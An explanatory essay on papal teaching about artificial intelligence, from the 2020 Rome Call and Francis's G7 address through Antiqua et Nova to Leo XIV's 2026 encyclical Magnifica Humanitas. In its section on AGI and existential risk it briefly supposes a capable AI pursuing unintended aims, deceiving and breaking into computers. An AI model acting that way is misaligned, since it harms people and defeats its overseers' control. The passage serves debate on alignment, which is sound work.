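# The papacy and artificial intelligence: Pope Francis to Pope Leo XIV

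## How the Vatican speaks about AI, and the Rome Call of 2020

The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and since 2016 its leaders have taken a growing part in the public debate over artificial intelligence. Francis, who became pope in 2013, led this work until his death in April 2025, and Leo XIV, elected the following month, has led it since. The best-known early step under Francis was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge that Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020. In 2026 Leo issued an encyclical on the subject, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

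The popes act on AI through the Holy See, the central government of the Church. In international law the Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small state that gives it independent territory. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and is a permanent observer at the United Nations, so its delegates can speak in debates but cannot vote in the General Assembly. A pope who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons can therefore lobby governments through his own ambassadors, which other religious leaders cannot do.

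### The ranks of papal documents

An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and among the most authoritative documents he ordinarily issues. Encyclicals are not normally regarded as infallible, but the Second Vatican Council taught in *Lumen Gentium* (1964) that Catholics owe a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will. A doctrinal note ranks lower. A dicastery, a department of the Holy See comparable to a ministry, issues it with the pope's approval. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's long treatment of AI from January 2025, is a doctrinal note. A papal message, such as the one for the World Day of Peace each 1 January, is the pope's own teaching, but it is tied to an occasion and carries less weight than an encyclical. A speech to a conference or summit usually carries less weight than a message.

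*Lumen Gentium* also says Catholics should judge how firmly a pope means something by the kind of document, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking. So it matters where a papal demand about AI first appears and whether popes repeat it. Catholics have more room to disagree with a pope's practical judgement (for example, that a particular treaty would work) than with the moral principle behind it. None of these documents legally binds governments or companies.

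### The principles of Catholic social doctrine

The papal texts on AI apply a body of teaching on society, work and politics that began in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour by Leo XIII, from whom the present pope took his name. Five of its principles recur:

- Human dignity: every person has the same worth simply by existing, so a court should not treat a defendant as nothing more than a risk score.
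- The common good: people need social conditions in which they and their associations can flourish, and a news feed that pleases each user separately can still wreck those conditions by destroying shared trust.
- Solidarity: people are responsible for one another, so a firm that gains from automation owes something to the workers it displaces.
- Subsidiarity: decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them well, so a school, and not its software supplier, should settle how pupils use a chatbot.
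- The universal destination of goods: the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so there are limits to a few companies' exclusive hold on data that millions of people produced.

The data example depends on a recent extension of the universal destination of goods. According to Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo's encyclical applies this principle to intangible and digital goods, and uses subsidiarity to guard against excessive concentration.

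In *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Francis also criticised what he called the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. A hospital would fit this description if it let software's estimate of cost per patient alone decide who gets treatment, but not if it merely used software to read scans. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, raised the same concern about systems that score people. He argued that a person's fundamental value "cannot be measured by data alone", and that an algorithm that judges people by their past behaviour leaves no room for mercy or for the hope that they can change.

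### How the Rome Call arose

Francis was speaking at the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door conferences in Rome between technologists and Church officials, theologians and ethicists. They had begun seven years earlier, in 2016, at Santa Maria sopra Minerva, the church in whose convent Galileo renounced his astronomy in 1633. According to The Atlantic's *Priests and theologians want to shape the future of AI*, Éric Salobir, a French priest who helped found the meetings, went to California to recruit the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, who then brought in other executives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft have both attended.

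Hoffman recalled suggesting that AI, once the technical problems were solved, might give fairer criminal sentences than human judges do. One of the Catholics present interrupted to ask whether people do not have "a right to be judged by humans". Hoffman's argument was about results, but the objection would stand even if the machine's sentences were better, because it concerns what a court owes the defendant.

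Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, became the best-known Catholic specialist on AI. He began a doctorate on AI and related technologies in 2009 and was teaching a course on theology and AI by 2012. This met with some bafflement, he recalled in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with AEI, a Washington think tank. Benanti advised the Vatican under Francis, and in October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him to a new 38-member advisory body on AI.

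Benanti was one of the main proponents of the Rome Call and of its key word, "algorethics", which Francis later used at the G7 summit. In Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, Benanti notes that machines can refuse someone a loan or affect a person's rights in court. He argues that such machines must take human moral values into account as well as execute code, so somebody must put those values into a form that an algorithm can compute. AI researchers would recognise this as a version of alignment, the problem of making a system act on the values people want it to have, and would add that putting values into computable form is the hard part.

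The Call came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body of scholars who study bioethics, then led by Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. He signed it on 28 February 2020, at the end of a congress in Rome, with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, John Kelly, an executive vice-president of IBM, and representatives of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's innovation ministry. Paglia traced the partnership to friendships he had formed with the heads of the companies, according to The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020). Fortune (2020) described Facebook, Google and Amazon as "notably absent". Francis endorsed the Call but did not sign it. Because it is a joint declaration with companies and public bodies, it does not rank as papal teaching.

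### The text of the Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short document that covers ethics, education and rights. The section on ethics asks that AI include every human being, serve the good of each and of all, and care for the planet. It adds that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The section on education calls for curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, and for offline services so that the elderly are not shut out. The section on rights contains the most concrete idea in the text, a "duty of explanation". People should be able to learn the logic by which an algorithm reached a decision and the algorithm's purpose. This section also encourages new regulation of high-risk technologies, such as facial recognition.

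The Rome Call then lists six principles. Transparency means that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, so a developer of credit-scoring software should be able to tell applicants why they were rejected. Inclusion means that developers must consider the needs of all human beings, which in practice would mean designing for and testing on people unlike the typical customer. Responsibility falls on those who design and deploy a system. Impartiality means that they must not create bias or act on it, which would require them to examine their training data and compare error rates between groups. The last two principles, reliability and "security and privacy", require that systems work reliably and securely and respect the privacy of users.

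The developer's tasks in the previous paragraph are mostly inferred, because the Call rarely goes into more detail than its principles. The research director of AI and Faith, an interfaith group, compared the Call with more than 30 other statements of AI ethics and found it one of the briefer and less explanatory. AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics* article points out that the reliability clause defines reliability by repeating the word, that the Call has no rule against harming people, and that it sets no consequences for signatories that break its principles, whereas the European Commission's expert guidelines cover auditing and redress for people whom a system has wronged. The article also notes that the Call doesn't mention God. The Call quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but no scripture, which is striking for a text from a pontifical academy and probably made it easier for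 companies and other religions to sign.

The organisers have since made the third principle stricter. In the RenAIssance Foundation's current online summary, *The call*, it is now "Accountability", meaning that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The 2020 wording required only that designers "proceed with responsibility and transparency".

### Who has signed

Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to spread the Call. Paglia had proposed the foundation, and Benanti was its scientific director. Universities were the first to sign the Call in numbers, with eight signing at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022. They included Notre Dame, the University of Navarra, Chuo University in Tokyo and the University of Johannesburg.

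Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Call on 10 January 2023, when Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed it with Paglia in the Vatican. Francis told the participants that it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023). Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders joined in Hiroshima in July 2024, at an event with eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) argued that, since 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition, the Call now represents most people on the planet. That does not follow, because the leaders who signed had not polled their believers, most of whom have presumably never heard of the document.

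Cisco signed the Rome Call in April 2024, Qualcomm in June 2025 and Salesforce in October 2025. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier signatories from the technology industry. It does not mention Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. Going by that list, the Call has attracted makers of chips, networks and business software but, leaving aside Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, few of the companies that build the most capable models.

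The RenAIssance Foundation's pages list names but give no official total. The newest entries in its *Civil society* list date from 29 January 2026. Work around the Call continues, and the foundation reports that the Academy signed a cooperation agreement on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November 2026.

### What the pledge has changed

The Call is voluntary, and its sponsors commit to little in the 2020 text, where they "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. The terms for new members go further. RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page requires an organisation to make concrete commitments to apply the principles and to report on what it has done, and the foundation seeks members that have taken no action incompatible with the Call. But the terms do not specify who receives the reports or when they are due, and they include no audit or penalty. The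 foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, records summits, signings and a study of AI in migration, but contains nothing on how signatories changed their products.

In their statements, the companies mostly say they already believed in the principles. IBM notes that the six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, told Catholic News Agency that they "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust. Salesforce spoke of "deepening" an existing commitment.

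IBM left the facial recognition business in June 2020, little more than three months after signing the Rome Call, which had singled out that technology. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) gives the company's reasons in its title, and the decision came two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd had set off protests across the United States. These circumstances are enough to explain the decision without the Vatican's influence. Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* reported that, by the time of the signing, IBM and Microsoft had both said they turned down business when a customer's plans made them uncomfortable. A signatory may have changed a product because of the Call, but neither the foundation's report nor these statements document a case.

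On the day of the signing, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them accountable. "Specificity is critical if we are going to tackle the harms," she said. Axios also quoted the journalist Karen Hao, who had warned a year earlier of "ethics-washing" in AI guidelines generally, where superficial promises replace action. Applied to the Call, the charge is that a company can appear beside an archbishop without making any enforceable commitment, and then tell legislators that it is policing itself.

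The Academy's spokesperson described the Call to Axios as a "first step toward awareness and engagement". Paglia went further, saying in a statement published by the RenAIssance Foundation that signing entails real costs and "industrial commitment" in how companies develop and distribute their products, but he gave no figure or example. His successor, Renzo Pegoraro, said when Salesforce signed that the aim was to put ethics into practice. "First step" was a fair defence in 2020, but it is weaker in 2026 because the terms of membership still have no outside check. The organisers have a better defence in the text of the Call, which describes legal regulation as "in some cases" indispensable. The Call was therefore not written as a substitute for law, however companies use their signatures. The Next Web complained, though, that it proposed no specific mechanism or restriction.

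Private conversations with AI companies may have achieved more than the Rome Call. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told The Atlantic that Catholic thought had informed some of the company's ethical commitments, and that a priest, a bishop and a theologian were among the few outside contributors to the document that sets out the values of its model, Claude. This is the company's own account, and contributing to a document is not the same as changing how a model behaves. Still, it is more definite evidence of Catholic influence than any of the signatories' statements above. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an adviser to Leo, conceded to the magazine that companies could manipulate such a relationship, but thought the Church should "stay in the game".

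Francis did not treat the industry's goodwill as enough. In his 2023 address to the Minerva Dialogues, he praised the many people in the industry who were trying to act ethically, then asked the executives present whether any national or international institution could hold technology companies accountable for what their products do to society and culture.

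## Pope Francis on AI: the peace message, the G7 address and Antiqua et Nova

In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis addressed heads of state and leaders of other religions as well as Catholics, and urged nations to adopt a binding treaty on AI. Six months later he spoke about AI at the G7, the forum of seven rich democracies. In January 2025, three months before he died, he approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence.

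### The peace message

Francis preferred the plural "forms of intelligence." He argued that each system imitates only some functions of the human mind, and that its effects depend on its design, its owners' aims and the setting in which they use it. He therefore refused to assume that AI would be good for peace.

Many of his worries concern people who never chose to deal with an algorithm. He warned that software may soon determine who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum. Because it removes the layers of people who used to handle such cases, a single error can multiply until it becomes a social inequality. Systems that rank citizens could set groups against each other. Text generators "hallucinate", producing plausible statements with no basis, which is dangerous when people use them for disinformation campaigns. Automation could enrich a few people while impoverishing many. In war,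 remote control already makes people less aware of what weapons do and who is responsible for it.

Francis traced these dangers to the technocratic paradigm, and especially to the loss of a "sense of limit". He warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology may lose control over themselves. This argument is religious, since it assumes that human beings are creatures who receive their fulfilment partly as a gift. He also argued more narrowly, on grounds that don't require faith, that nobody should treat a prediction about a person as a verdict, because algorithms give statistical approximations and some part of reality always escapes measurement.

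Near the end of the peace message, Francis called for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms", with international organisations coordinating its enforcement. He had already written that it was not enough to presume that designers would behave ethically, which is a fair comment on voluntary pledges such as the Rome Call. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor to have a voice in the debate. He did not specify which uses the treaty would forbid, who would inspect, or what would happen to a state that broke it. A treaty covering everything from credit scoring to missiles would also be very hard to negotiate.

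Francis did not repeat his request for a treaty at the G7, and it does not appear in *Antiqua et Nova*. *Lumen Gentium* teaches that repetition is a sign of how firmly a pope means something. By that standard, the request carries less weight than his position on weapons, which he later strengthened. In the peace message he demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of autonomous weapons but did not call for a ban.

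### The G7 address

Francis spoke to the G7 at Borgo Egnazia, in the southern Italian region of Apulia, on 14 June 2024. He was the first pope to do so, according to Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). Speakers had a time limit, so he read out only part of his text, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but the full text went into the official record.

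The full address, in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), begins by calling AI above all a tool. Francis compared it to the flint knives that early humans used both to cut hides and to kill each other, and said that AI too will do good or harm depending on its use. But a knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, he said, while an AI system can adapt to its task and make its own choices on the way to a goal. He added that neither users nor programmers would fully control advanced systems. He also insisted that no technology is neutral, because every tool lets some people do things and prevents others, and reflects its makers' outlook. This is in slight tension with his claim that AI's effects depend on its use. Perhaps the best reading is that use decides the outcome, but designers have already made some uses much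 easier than others.

Francis based his main argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several options by fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which for Francis requires practical wisdom (he used the Greek *phronesis*) about what is worth doing and how it will affect others. For example, a route planner chooses the fastest road, but the driver decides whether the journey is worth making. Francis concluded that people must always make the decisions, and that human dignity depends on keeping proper control over what AI programs choose.

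Francis's example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. The program predicts whether the prisoner will offend again, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it may also use ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An old unpaid parking fine could count against someone. Francis objected first that such data can carry prejudice, and that a judge who relies on the score in effect lets the machine decide. Better data might reduce the prejudice, but it would not answer his second objection, which he had also raised at the Minerva Dialogues in 2023. He said that human beings develop and can surprise us, which a machine "cannot take into account".

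That claim is too strong if taken literally, since a program can register that a prisoner's conduct has improved, and human judges also predict from the past. In Francis's view, however, a program cannot give a person credit for a change that the record does not yet show. This objection is close to the one Reid Hoffman had met at the same meetings.

Francis moved directly from the choice-decision distinction to war. He asked the leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use, starting with tighter human control. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human ..." he said. The case for a ban applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, because it would still kill without anybody having decided on that death.

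Francis's address is less successful on generative AI. He called such systems "reinforcing" rather than generative, saying that they search large stores of data, repeat the ideas they find and treat the most repeated as the most valid. That describes a search engine better than a language model, which computes its text from patterns learned in training. It also fits poorly with *Antiqua et Nova*, which accepted only seven months later that AI can suggest novel solutions its programmers had not foreseen. His concern for education holds up better. Students who hand in fluent AI-generated text without thinking it through lose the reflection that the essay was meant to produce, even if the text is original.

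### What the G7 leaders took up

The G7 (2024) leaders thanked Francis and wrote in their summary of the session that his contribution had "enriched and steered the discussion". They endorsed AI that is transparent, centred on people and respectful of human and workers' rights, but the summary does not mention weapons.

The AI section of the G7 communiqué contains neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a binding treaty on AI. The leaders recognised the need for a framework for "responsible" development of military AI and encouraged more states to endorse a political declaration supporting this. This approach accepts military AI and tries to regulate it, whereas Francis wanted to ban autonomous weapons altogether. The leaders also promised a way to monitor the existing code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and a "brand" to identify companies that take part voluntarily. They announced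 an action plan on AI at work.

The leaders agreed that AI must not interfere with judges' power to decide. Francis cannot have been the source of that line, though it looks like a response to his example of the prisoner, because G7 justice ministers had settled on almost the same words in Venice in May, a month before he spoke. He and the governments already agreed in general terms on work and human-centred AI. The AI section shows no change in their position on the point where he asked them to give something up.

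### Who issued Antiqua et Nova, and why

Two departments of the Holy See wrote *Antiqua et Nova*: the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, under Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, under Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025, and they dated it 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work is the basis for much of its argument. The title, Latin for "ancient and new", alludes to a verse in Matthew's Gospel.

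The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) addresses parents, teachers, pastors and bishops first, then anyone who thinks technology should serve people. The doctrine department has often used such notes to correct errors, but as the essay *AI and the Vatican* points out, this one has a different purpose. The social ethicist Alexander Filipović sees it as a summary that brings together what popes and Vatican bodies had already said (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*). Press coverage focused on regulation, according to Commonweal, although much of the text is about what a human being is.

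### The argument that the two intelligences differ in kind

*Antiqua et Nova* begins its discussion of intelligence with how computer scientists have used the word. When John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, they set out to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Under both standards, a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, whatever process produces them.

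*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence, by contrast, as a faculty of the whole person. Aquinas distinguished two modes of this single intelligence. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning from premises to a judgement. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and gives it a foundation. A student checking a geometry proof uses *ratio* to go from line to line, and *intellectus* to see that the starting points are true or that a line follows. Computation resembles *ratio*, but the Vatican finds nothing in a machine that corresponds to *intellectus*.

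Antiqua et Nova describes three more ways in which human intelligence differs from AI. Human intelligence is embodied. In Catholic teaching, soul and body form a single nature, so people learn from illness, reconciliation or a sunset as well as from information. Human intelligence is also relational, because people learn with and through others. Finally, it is open to truth. People ask why things are as they are even when the answer has no use, and the Vatican holds that this desire ultimately leads to God. The document concludes that "intelligence" means different things when applied to humans and to AI, and that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial version of it.

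The wording of that conclusion is inconsistent. One paragraph says that AI's computational abilities are "only a fraction" of the mind's capacities and that AI cannot "currently" match moral discernment. The next calls those abilities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality. The first wording leaves open the possibility that a better machine could close the gap, so the claim of a difference in kind needs the second, stronger wording. The point about bodies needs it too, since engineers can give a robot cameras, touch sensors and years of experience. The Vatican would have to reply that a robot's body still does not form one nature with a soul.

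### The functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would deny that anything is missing. Hilary Putnam, who did much to formulate the view in the 1960s and later gave it up, proposed that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in linking inputs, other mental states and behaviour. Neurons or silicon might play that role. Suppose a system can explain a theorem, apply it to an unfamiliar case and find the mistake in somebody else's proof. On a functionalist account, the system understands if it has everything that plays the role of understanding.

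Putnam's functionalism concerns internal organisation as well as output, so the objection that Turing's test ignores how a machine produces its answers does not apply to it. Turing answered those who demand an inner life in the paper that the Vatican cites. He argued that nobody can observe another person's thinking, and that we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. On this reasoning, we should extend the same courtesy to a machine that behaves as well as a person.

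The Vatican replies to functionalism in a footnote, which says that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". This will not persuade anyone who thinks intelligence consists only of functions. Another footnote and Aquinas together offer a better answer. Understanding a message means getting past its physical form, such as a string of code, to its meaning, and the Vatican argues that this capacity needs a personal subject to be fully realised. Aquinas held that the intellect abstracts the nature of a thing from particular examples, as when someone who has seen several triangles comes to know what a triangle is. He concluded that no bodily organ could do this by itself and that the power belongs to an immaterial soul. On this view, a machine might sort triangles perfectly without anyone in it knowing what a triangle is.

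A Catholic answer to Turing's point about other people is that we credit them with a rational nature because of the kind of being they are, not because they perform well. They have this capacity whether they exercise it well, badly or not at all, so an unconscious patient does not lose it. This protects people who would fail any test of performance, but it also means that no performance by a machine, however good, could count as evidence against the theory.

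John Searle reached part of the same conclusion in 1980 without theology. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. Functionalists reply that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands. Searle thought that brains produce understanding biologically, so his argument doesn't support the claim about the soul. The Vatican's case is therefore strong for readers who already accept that claim. For others, it shows that "intelligence" has two senses, but not that machines can't have it in the second sense.

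The note also conflates two meanings of "functionalism", the theory of mind just described and the habit of valuing people by the work they can do. The Vatican fears that the theory encourages the habit, and it may, but a philosopher can believe that minds are functional systems and still hold that a newborn and a Nobel laureate have equal worth.

### What follows in practice

The Vatican holds that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences. People therefore cannot pass responsibility to a machine. Someone must be accountable at each stage of a decision made with AI, and those who follow a system's results remain responsible for the power they delegated to it. *Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges that deep neural networks make this difficult, because their workings are obscure and harm may take years to appear. It does not settle how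 a court should divide blame between, for example, a developer and a hospital. Most functionalists could accept these rules for today's systems, even if they reject the Vatican's view of the mind.

They would have more trouble with the treatment of AI as a person. The Vatican holds that AI can only simulate empathy, that presenting it as a person is always wrong, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave violation. Children who get used to chatbots may start to treat teachers as dispensers of information. Lonely adults may replace relationships with an imitation, although the note welcomes AI that helps people connect with each other. If a machine could really understand and feel, calling it a person might not be a misrepresentation, so this practical rule depends on the metaphysics. Leo XIV restated the underlying difference between humans and machines in his encyclical.

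The Vatican accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs, but says it often forces workers to keep up with machines, takes away their skills and puts them under automated surveillance. It asks that AI assist human judgement, not replace it. Catholic teaching treats work as a path to personal growth as well as a source of income, so paying displaced workers a generous allowance would presumably solve only part of the problem.

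Antiqua et Nova says that AI may help with diagnosis and bring care to isolated people, but that decisions about treatment must always remain with a human being. This rule is clear for a choice between surgery and palliative care, but less clear for an insulin pump that adjusts the dose by itself, unless the decision is the one the doctor and patient made when they set up the pump. The note also warns of a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy patients get advanced prevention while others lack basic services.

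In education, AI can offer quick feedback and individual help, especially where teachers are scarce, but it cannot replicate what a teacher's physical presence does for students. The Vatican criticises programs that supply answers instead of leading students to find them, and asks that any use of AI be transparent. On war, it repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, adding that they undermine the principle of force as a last resort by making war easier to wage, and could set off an arms race.

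### Artificial general intelligence and existential risk

*Antiqua et Nova* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that could work across all cognitive domains and perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It reports that many researchers aspire to build one, that some expect "superintelligence" beyond human capacities, and that others fear these possibilities could eclipse the human person. It calls AGI "hypothetical" and does not predict whether or when it will arrive. It warns that people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning, and calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry.

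Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk in its chapter on warfare. The Vatican reasons that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of mass destruction, and some AI researchers fear that such technology could threaten whole regions or humanity itself. The note states that this danger "demands serious attention". The next paragraph says that these "theoretical risks" deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is the misuse of AI by malicious people.

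Antiqua et Nova addresses only part of what worries alignment researchers. They fear that a capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended, even without a weapon or a malicious user. The document comes closest to this concern in its chapter on ethics, where the Vatican admits that human control may diminish as systems learn more independently, and asks how to ensure that they serve people's good. But the same paragraph asserts that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, which is exactly what alignment researchers doubt. The difference in kind between human and machine intelligence doesn't protect against this risk either, because a system with no understanding in Aquinas's sense could still perform well enough to plan, deceive and break into computers.

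## Leo XIV's name and his encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Robert Prevost, an American who had studied mathematics and worked for years as a missionary in Peru, became Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. Two days later he explained his choice of name to the cardinals. His main reason, among several, was that Leo XIII, in *Rerum Novarum*, had "addressed the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution" (Crux, *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence*, 2025). He said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to AI, which posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor" (USCCB, *Pope Leo*, 2025).

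Leo XIII wrote in 1891, when industrial workers had few legal protections. He defended private property against the socialists, but he also held that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers could form associations, and that the state should protect them. By taking Leo XIII's name, Leo XIV treated AI from the start as a question about work, property and power. This explains much of his encyclical, including why it disappointed readers who hoped for a theory of machine minds.

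The parallel with *Rerum Novarum* is weaker on timing. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, notes in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) that *Rerum Novarum* responded to more than a century of industrial development, whereas it is far too soon to know how AI will play out. Leo could answer that factory workers should not have had to wait a century for the Church's response.

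During his first year, Leo sent or delivered several shorter texts on AI. In June 2025 he told a Rome conference on AI and corporate governance that access to data, however extensive, is not intelligence, and he worried about AI's effect on children's intellectual development. In November he told a congress on AI and medicine that devices must not come between patients and those who care for them. In December he asked a conference on AI and "our common home" (Francis's phrase for the earth) how AI could serve everyone and not just concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. All three themes return in the encyclical, which carries much greater authority.

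### Babel, Jerusalem and private power

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. It is about 42,000 words long, and he does not discuss AI directly until paragraph 97. Michael McCarthy, a Jesuit at Boston College, was struck by "how little there is about AI as such" (Boston College's *Pope Leo XIV*). The first two chapters review the history and principles of Catholic social doctrine, which Leo then applies to AI.

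Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible (paragraphs 7–10). At Babel, people who share one language build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls together. Leo warns against a "Babel syndrome" and recommends Nehemiah's way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, a long commentary on the encyclical, could not see what was supposed to be wrong with Babel, apart from its efficiency. A commenter on *RTMH* replied that the builders want glory but also fear being scattered, so they try to secure their future by their own power. The commenter saw the same mixture of pride and fear in AI companies that race because a rival might get there first.

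In paragraphs 5 and 95, Leo observes that technological power increasingly belongs to private actors rather than states, and that it is opaque and escapes public oversight. He therefore applies subsidiarity to companies as well as governments. He argues that a platform that sets the conditions for access, visibility and economic opportunity must not impose them "from above in an opaque and unilateral manner". ITIF objects that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, and that AI has no monopolies in the antitrust sense, since OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all compete with older giants. The second point has some merit, but Leo is closer to complaining that even three competing companies can make decisions that affect a billion people who have no say in them.

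### What the encyclical would require of a hiring algorithm

In paragraph 98, Leo describes current AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built". Developers create a framework in which the system grows, without designing every detail, so its internal representations and computations remain largely unknown. This is a good short description of how companies train neural networks. The rules in the following paragraphs are harder to satisfy because so much about the systems' internal workings is unknown.

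Leo argues in paragraph 102 that when AI affects people's rights and opportunities, its use is "never a purely technical matter". A supermarket chain buying software to rank 5,000 applications for 100 jobs, for example, could not leave the purchase to its IT department. It would have to ask what personal data the software uses and whether its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Leo also warns in paragraph 103 that letting an algorithm select who is "worthy" allows people to dodge responsibility. If the software marks down a woman for a four-year gap in her employment, which she spent nursing her father, someone at the chain must be able to hear her explanation and overrule the score.

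In paragraph 104, Leo denies that AI is morally neutral, which also applies to the supplier's work. If its engineers trained the software to look for people who resemble the chain's longest-serving staff, they have already made a judgement about what a good worker is, and may have penalised carers without meaning to. Leo demands accountability in paragraph 105, so the chain and the supplier would have to agree in advance who is responsible for what, and the woman would need a way to challenge the result. In paragraph 106 he asks for a slower pace, so the chain might try the software in two shops and study whom it rejects before using it everywhere. These steps are one way to apply Leo's principles, but he does not prescribe them himself.

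Mowshowitz thinks Leo's complaint is really about law and procedure, which also leave no room for mercy. He argues that strict rules often help the poor, because poor people lack connections and are met with mistrust. He says poor applicants lost places when American universities dropped the SAT, a standardised admissions test, in the name of equality. He also objects that neither an AI nor a human mind can provide the accountability Leo wants, so requiring it "amounts to a prohibition". He seems to think Leo is demanding a complete account of how the system reached its result.

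He has a point about fairness. The chain can test its software on thousands of applications and measure the bias, which it could hardly do with a manager's hunches. But somebody has to run the test and act on the results, and even if the software is fairer on average, the woman with the gap in her record still needs someone to appeal to. This kind of accountability doesn't require anyone to work out what happens inside a neural network.

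### Alignment, data and "disarming" AI

In paragraph 107, Leo discusses alignment and asks whose values an AI system should follow. He writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". If a company trains its own moral outlook into a model and millions of people use the model for advice, that outlook becomes an "invisible infrastructure" that nobody voted for. Leo wants open discussion of these ethical frameworks, shared standards of social justice to test them against, and politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

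Bishop Paul Tighe of the Dicastery for Culture and Education contributed to the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, according to McLellan (2026) in *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership*. The constitution is public, so anyone can discuss it, which is part of what Leo asks. But Anthropic chose the contributors and keeps the final word. A Muslim or an atheist could object to a bishop's influence on Claude on the same grounds that Leo gives in paragraph 107.

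Two writers who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity disagree about this paragraph. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls it "good stuff" and is glad that Leo leaves open the possibility of slowing AI down. Mowshowitz thinks community consultation would delay the spread of useful applications without slowing the development of more dangerous models. Leo's wording does not distinguish between spreading applications and developing models, and Mowshowitz is right that they call for different policies.

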